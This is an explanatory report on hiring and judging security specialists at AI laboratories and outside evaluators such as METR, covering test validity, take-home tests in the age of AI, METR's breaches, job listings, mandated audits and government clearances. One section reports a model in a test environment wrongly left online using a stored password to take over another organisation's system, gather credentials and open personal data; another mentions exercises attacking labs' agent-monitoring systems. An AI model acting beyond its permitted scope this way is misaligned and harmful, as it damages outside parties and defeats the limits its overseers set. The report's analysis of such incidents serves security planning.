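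Work samples take time to prepare, and applicants with jobs and children may refuse to spend a weekend on one. Work samples and job knowledge tests are also generally unsuitable when new staff learn the necessary skills after they are hired, as Sackett and colleagues point out. For an engineer moving into security, a laboratory could instead use a structured interview, or teach a short lesson and see how well she applies it.

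Contest results look like work samples for attackers, but nobody in this literature reports how well they predict job performance. Contest players know there is a flaw to find, while a professional tester has to decide when to give up on a system that may be sound. Teams often share the credit, and winners don't have to write a report or repair the damage. Laboratories therefore have good reason to interview people with strong results, but little reason to hire them without an interview.

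The new table also omits reference checks. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of these checks at 0.26 in 1998, but the true figure may be lower, since most of their other estimates turned out to be too high. Former employers often confirm only dates and job titles because they fear a lawsuit. Security is a small field, so a laboratory can often find someone who has worked with the applicant, but informal enquiries favour well-connected applicants and might reveal to a current employer that someone plans to leave. A reference is more useful if the laboratory asks about specific events, such as what the applicant did during a particular incident.

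### What AI does to take-home tests

A take-home test is a work sample that applicants complete alone, usually over several days. Employers like it because it takes little of their staff's time, but nobody can see who did the work. AI models can now find flaws, write code and draft a security report, so a weak applicant may hand in an excellent answer.

Applicants' use of AI could make a hiring test much less useful, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 applicants are able to do the job and that, without AI, 80 percent of the able applicants and 15 percent of the others pass the test. About 37 percent of those who pass are then able. If AI raises these pass rates to 95 and 70 percent, about 73 people pass and only about 13 percent of them are able, which is close to the 10 percent among all applicants.

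A ban on AI is hard to enforce when applicants take tests at home, and for many jobs it would mean testing them without a tool they would use at work. Anthropic expects its insider-risk investigators to use Claude to speed up their work, and OpenAI expects the staff who simulate attacks to use its technology too. Anthropic asks applicants to confirm that they understand its guidelines on using AI during the hiring process. It says it wants people who work thoughtfully with Claude but also wants to understand applicants' own skills. A model could easily write the essay that its application form asks for, which is about why the applicant wants to work there and should ideally be 200 to 400 words.

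A better approach is to follow the take-home test with a supervised conversation. The interviewer can change one assumption, such as adding an outside supplier to the design, and ask what the applicant would do differently. Someone who understood the original answer can adapt it in a few minutes. The employer can also allow AI and make the task harder. Another option is to hand out a report written by a model and ask which of its ten findings are wrong, since security staff increasingly spend their time on similar work.

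Laboratories should still test some skills without AI. A commercial model's guardrails can block a defender's work during an attack, as they did at Hugging Face, and a responder who can't read a log without help would then struggle to investigate.

Bounties and published research also may not show how much of the work a person did. In Hacktron's intrusion at OpenAI, Claude solved the hardest technical step, but the researchers chose the target, recognised what the stolen tokens could do and knew when to stop. An employer reviewing such a record needs to ask which parts the person contributed, and those parts may be what the job requires.

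### Why a second test helps less than it should

The same example, without AI, shows why employers use more than one test. The first test passes 8 able applicants and 13.5 others. If those who pass take a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, 6.4 of the able applicants and about 2 of the others pass again. The share of able people among those who pass rises from 37 percent to about 76 percent.

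This example overstates how accurate real tests are. Its correlation between passing the first test and being able to do the job is 0.47, which is higher than the validity of any single method in Sackett's table. It also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unrealistic. Two interviewers may both overrate a confident speaker. A capable but anxious applicant may fail both an interview and a timed exercise, and someone who has practised common interview questions may pass both without being able to do the job.

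The studies that Sackett and colleagues collected give a rough estimate of 0.38 for the correlation between work samples and general ability tests. If the tests had only good job performance in common, the correlation would be about 0.10, the product of their validities (0.33 × 0.31). They must therefore share a good deal that has little to do with measured performance, such as skill at taking tests.

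Suppose that, because of such overlap, 40 percent of the unable applicants who passed the first test also pass the second, instead of 15 percent, while 90 percent of the able ones pass it. Then 7.2 able and 5.4 unable applicants pass both tests, so only 57 percent of those who pass are able. The second test still helps, but much less than the simple calculation suggests.

An employer can reduce the overlap in mistakes between tests by varying their form and who marks them. A written design review marked without names and a spoken incident exercise with a different interviewer probably share fewer mistakes than two interviews on the same afternoon. Interviewers should also record their scores before they talk to each other, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the rest.

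### The cost of rejecting the wrong people

Each additional test also rejects some able people. Two independent tests reject 3.6 of the 10 able applicants. If half of the remaining 6.4 accept a job elsewhere, the company hires about three.

The value of the second test depends on how hard it is to find able applicants. The test removes about 11.5 unable people and 1.6 able ones, or roughly seven to one. If the company would otherwise hire everyone who passed the first test, the second is worth using unless losing an able applicant does more harm than about seven bad hires. That is very unlikely for an analyst's job with hundreds of applicants, but possible for a specialist in chip security whom the company might need another year to find, particularly if it would notice and move a bad hire within a month.

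Luck plays a larger role when there are very few applicants. If only two able people apply, one test has a 4 percent chance of rejecting both, and requiring applicants to pass two independent tests raises that chance to 13 percent. A company that rejects both might conclude that no qualified candidates exist and report a shortage that its own selection process partly caused.

Companies tend to underestimate the mistake of rejecting good applicants, because those people do their good work somewhere else, where the company doesn't see it. The whole team remembers the trouble a bad hire causes, and managers who learn only from bad hires will keep adding tests and requirements. A company could check whether it is rejecting good applicants by looking up, a few years later, what became of the people it turned down.

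Wrong rejections may also be more common among Black applicants. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues collected, the average gap between White and Black people's scores was about three times as large on work samples as in structured interviews. An employer that judges applicants by a single work sample may therefore reject able Black applicants whom a structured interview would have identified.

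When able candidates are scarce, a company can invite anyone who passes at least one of two tests to a longer, supervised exercise. In the example, this keeps 9.6 of the 10 able applicants but also admits about 25 unable ones, so the company's experts have to spend more time on assessment. The company can also hire someone promising for a trial period, with narrow access and a colleague who reviews their work. This makes a hiring mistake much less damaging, but it doesn't work for jobs that need wide access from the first day, such as leading the response to an intrusion.

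## Security staff at organisations that test and audit AI models

External evaluators, which are outside organisations that test or audit a developer's models or practices, find it harder to hire security staff than laboratories do. A laboratory's own security engineers can write a work-sample test and mark the answers, but an evaluator may be hiring its first security specialist and have nobody who can tell a good answer from a merely confident one. Evaluators need security specialists because they see some of the information that laboratories guard most carefully.

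### What an evaluator holds

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a list quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw test scores of unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key employees and learned which staff Anthropic credited with particular advances. Those names would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service deciding whom to recruit.

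Anthropic thinks some of the evidence it shares with auditors would help its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But redaction does not protect METR's full report, which had about 100 pages, so a limit on how much data can leave the network would hardly slow its theft.

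Evaluators also hold credentials. In an August post on its security, METR (2026) put keys to unreleased models, and to models without their usual safeguards, in its second most sensitive category of data. A developer can cancel these keys if they are stolen. The most sensitive category includes information about model designs, training methods and internal incidents, which a developer can't make secret again after a leak. The list for that category doesn't mention model weights.

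Some evaluators also know where a laboratory's defences fail. METR's *Updates* page describes two three-week exercises in 2026 in which METR staff attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. An employee of Redwood Research took part in the second. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses, and an intruder who obtained the testers' notes could exploit any that the companies had not yet repaired.

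A thief who finds a laboratory too hard to steal from may try its evaluator instead, much as China obtained F-35 designs through contractors. The evaluator's security team is probably much smaller than the laboratory's. In summer 2026, METR had just hired a security lead and was planning to hire a full-time security engineer.

An evaluator can reduce the risk by working on the laboratory's own machines. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. This arrangement allows sensitive documents to stay on Anthropic's network, where its security staff can protect them. However, the company may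 be able to see which documents the evaluators open. The six employees also remember what they read, so an attacker could still gain information by bribing, deceiving or threatening them.

### METR's two security incidents

In February 2026, METR (2026) published a description of its defences, which would compare well with those of many larger organisations. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers who are evaluating a model can see its answers. METR checks new employees' backgrounds and references, and they practise responding to awkward questions about their work. Its computers run only approved programs, and its alert system escalates any warning that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. METR tests and audits its defences at least once a year and gets regular feedback on them from outside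 experts.

METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification. For a Type I report, an accounting firm examines whether an organisation has designed suitable controls as of a particular date. A Type II report also examines whether the controls worked over a period of months.

The first incident happened a month after METR described these defences, on a machine most of them didn't cover. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to build the application on the server, and a flaw in it switched off the login check without warning. An intruder found the server, obtained the key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of model credits that a developer had given METR for free.

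That is almost $29,000 a day, but METR didn't notice at first because its normal work also uses models very heavily and produces many strange error messages. METR wasn't paying for the usage, so it received no bill, and it had no way to set a spending limit on the key. Its internal barriers limited the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive models or data. METR has since clarified its rules on using its credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts where it can.

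In May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database of test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but someone had put sensitive results in it by mistake. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

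METR deserves credit for publishing these details, which few organisations would volunteer. It depended heavily on warnings, since a tip-off alerted it to the attackers and an independent researcher reported the flaw. METR now keeps its public applications separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should expose less.

### The jobs METR advertises

After the two incidents, METR advertised several security jobs. The table describes three of them: *Chief Information Security Officer*, *Platform Engineer, Application Security* and *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

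| Job | Main tasks | Experience requested | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officer | Plan METR's security, manage its security staff, advise on new partnerships before METR commits to them | Responsibility for an organisation's security, or for high-stakes security projects | $402,048–$578,583 |
| Application security engineer | Contain AI agents during tests, repair flaws, control what people and agents can reach | 7 years in security, software or a related field | $328,000–$579,000 |
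| Cyberforensics researcher | Investigate incidents inside laboratories for up to several weeks at a time, attack monitoring systems | Investigation of severe incidents from start to finish | $402,048–$578,583 |

The first two jobs protect METR, while the third mainly involves examining other organisations. An evaluator can be very good at one kind of work and poor at the other, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that people who can find its weaknesses can also protect its confidential information.

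METR is advertising for a chief information security officer to take over responsibilities now spread across several teams, and some that nobody has. The person must be able to plan a strategy and also personally investigate an incident. A small team needs someone who can do both, but few senior managers still can.

METR deliberately runs programs written by models it doesn't trust, including early versions of unreleased models. Its application security engineer therefore has to protect METR from these models as well as from people outside.

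METR's pay is high for a non-profit. The four laboratory jobs compared earlier offered base salaries of $245,000 to $490,000, and laboratories can also give employees shares. METR can afford a few such salaries because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator with a $2 million budget would spend at least a fifth of it to pay one person what METR offers its chief information security officer.

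The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, pays much less. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs with total pay of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. It was then setting up a security engineering team to help researchers work quickly and safely. Recruits had to pass the government's basic personnel check, and the institute preferred those eligible for a higher clearance.

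### A test environment left connected to the internet

An evaluator's mistake can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises an example from Anthropic's share prospectus. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions were to disable web access. Four models got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had not disclosed these failures before the prospectus.

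An early version of a model kept trying to complete a task that had no solution. It found a stored password and used it to take control of another organisation's system, where it collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal data. The model had been told to break into things and continued to do so outside the test, and Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

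The company told everyone affected, suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments. A configuration error by a tester or its client can therefore delay tests meant to make a model safer. Published accounts don't establish whether Anthropic or its partner made the mistake. In a joint test, each side can easily assume that the other has checked the connection.

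Such errors become likely when there are many tests. If someone leaves the connection open in 1 percent of test environments, the chance that at least one of 200 is open is about 87 percent. If a second person or an automatic check catches 95 percent of these errors, the chance falls to about 10 percent. One simple check is to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment and refuse to start the model if this works. The block on outside traffic should also be on equipment the model can't change.

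A test that runs overnight also needs someone on duty with the authority to stop it, since a model can do a lot in 34 hours, including while staff are asleep. METR said in August that a first search of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### Audits required by law

So far, evaluators have mostly worked by invitation, but some of their work is becoming compulsory. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and California has provided for a register of AI auditors. Dario Amodei wants federal law to go further. According to WPXI, he has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license, and for evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies.

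How much these audits improve information security depends on what auditors must examine and what skills they must have. An audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework can cover security, because most frameworks include a commitment to protect model weights. But an auditor could check this commitment by reading the company's security policy or by hiring people to try to break in, and these methods would give very different levels of assurance. A register of auditors shows who offers audits, but it is evidence of skill only if auditors have to prove their skill to join.

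In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for evaluators with expertise in assessing the capabilities of frontier models, including how such assessments can go wrong. This is a different skill from finding a path through a company's network. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR largely meets this standard. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but accepts free access to models. The $600,000 in stolen credits suggests how much such access can be worth. METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they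 might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The competence and independence requirements can conflict. The people who know a laboratory's systems best have often worked there and may own its shares. An auditor that excludes them has to find security specialists who understand AI clusters but have no stake in the companies that run most of them. Former employees could sell their shares, but they may be reluctant to do so for an audit that lasts a few weeks.

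Auditors may need fairly few security specialists. If a law covered five developers and each annual audit took three specialists 11 weeks, the length of METR's study, the audits would require 165 weeks of work a year, or three or four full-time staff. If the specialists stayed inside the companies all year, 15 would be needed. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks even METR's six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns that most of their time will go on keeping up with internal documents. Suzu Labs works in AI security and may benefit from demand for larger audits, but six people can examine only a small part of a frontier laboratory.

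### How to judge an expert without being one

An evaluator that can't assess security specialists can get help from a specialist at another organisation. The specialist could design a work sample, join the interviews and score the technical answers, while the evaluator's own staff judge whether the applicant listens and explains things clearly. This costs little, but the outside specialist doesn't bear the consequences of a poor choice, and the most qualified interviewers often work for laboratories. It would be awkward for an evaluator to choose its head of security on the advice of a company it audits, and the company might try to hire the best applicant itself.

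A paid trial project shows more of an applicant's work. At $200 an hour, two weeks cost $16,000, little compared with a salary of $400,000. The applicant should work on a copy of the system that contains no secrets, since the evaluator doesn't yet know whether to trust them. The main weaknesses are that people with full-time jobs often can't take two weeks off and that someone still has to mark the results.

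A non-expert can do part of the assessment of applicants by counting the flaws they find. Suppose two applicants separately review the same system. The first finds 10 real flaws and the second finds 8, including 4 that the first also found. The first has found half of the second's flaws, so a rough guess is that she has found half of all the flaws. The total would then be 20 (10 × 8 ÷ 4), of which the two together have found 14. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones they catch again.

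This estimate is probably too optimistic, because both applicants will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. They also have to demonstrate each flaw, so that a long list of imaginary problems doesn't look impressive. Alternatively, a borrowed specialist can hide ten flaws in the copy beforehand. Anyone can then count how many the applicant finds, though the count doesn't show whether the applicant would fix the most important ones first.

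Asking known specialists for references is quicker. An evaluator could ask five of them separately whom they would call if they discovered an intruder tonight, and look for names that come up more than once. But the evaluator must already know at least one good specialist. Because the field is small, the people it asks may also be friends with one another, and could all overlook a very good engineer at a bank.

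An evaluator that hires an outside firm doesn't have to judge individuals, although it still has to choose the firm. METR uses the consultancy Calif, which checked its investigation of the March incident and carried out additional test attacks after the one in May. A firm has experience from many clients and can start quickly. But it has a reason to recommend more of its own services, and it can't decide for the evaluator how much inconvenience researchers should accept.

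As with laboratories, how well consultants work seems to depend on the problem. Some years ago, one employer who had hired security consultants a couple of times found it no harder than other hiring. But people who wanted help against targeted attacks by states had tried several consultants without finding one who met their needs. Going by these two experiences, an evaluator can reasonably buy help with device management and login systems, but will probably have to search much longer for someone who can contain an unreleased model that is good at hacking.

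Small evaluators could also share a security team. Four specialists at $450,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year, or $300,000 for each of six organisations, which is less than the cost of hiring one specialist. However, an intruder who gets into the shared systems may reach the secrets of all six organisations and of every laboratory they work with. The six may also need help on the same day, such as when someone discovers a flaw in software they all use. Sharing staff but keeping systems separate would limit the risk from intruders but cost more.

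For a first security hire, the best combination is probably an interviewer borrowed from another organisation and a short trial task containing hidden flaws, because they test both judgement and technical skill. An outside firm can do the routine work in the meantime, but it shouldn't choose the person who will later decide whether to renew its contract.

### Government pay and clearances

Government agencies that test models or respond to AI incidents have the same difficulty judging experts. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, finds that federal hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and assess AI security specialists quickly. In the report, "AI security" covers studying model behaviour as well as protecting networks.

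Even the faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several more, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. If the clearance process starts only after hiring ends, the specialist may begin classified work 9 to 18 months after applying, by which time the model the agency wanted to examine may have been replaced twice.

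Lower pay makes the wait harder to accept. The ordinary federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025, less than half the minimum METR offers its chief information security officer. Some people will take the lower salary because they want to serve the public or because the government can show them intelligence that no private employer has. Even they may give up if another employer makes an offer in the third month of the wait.

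The clearance rules also exclude many qualified people. Only American citizens can get the clearances that a crisis would often require, and past drug use can disqualify or discourage applicants. Specialists from AI companies often own shares that create a conflict of interest, and few want to sell them to work briefly for the government. One hiring procedure LawAI examined lets an agency share the cost of a temporary employee with the person's usual employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, which have much of the expertise.

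LawAI's main proposal is a reserve corps of specialists who get their clearances and train together in advance, so that the government can call on them within days. The government could also pay contractors to be available at short notice. Both arrangements have to be in place before a crisis. During one, a laboratory may not want to lend the government people it needs for its own security.
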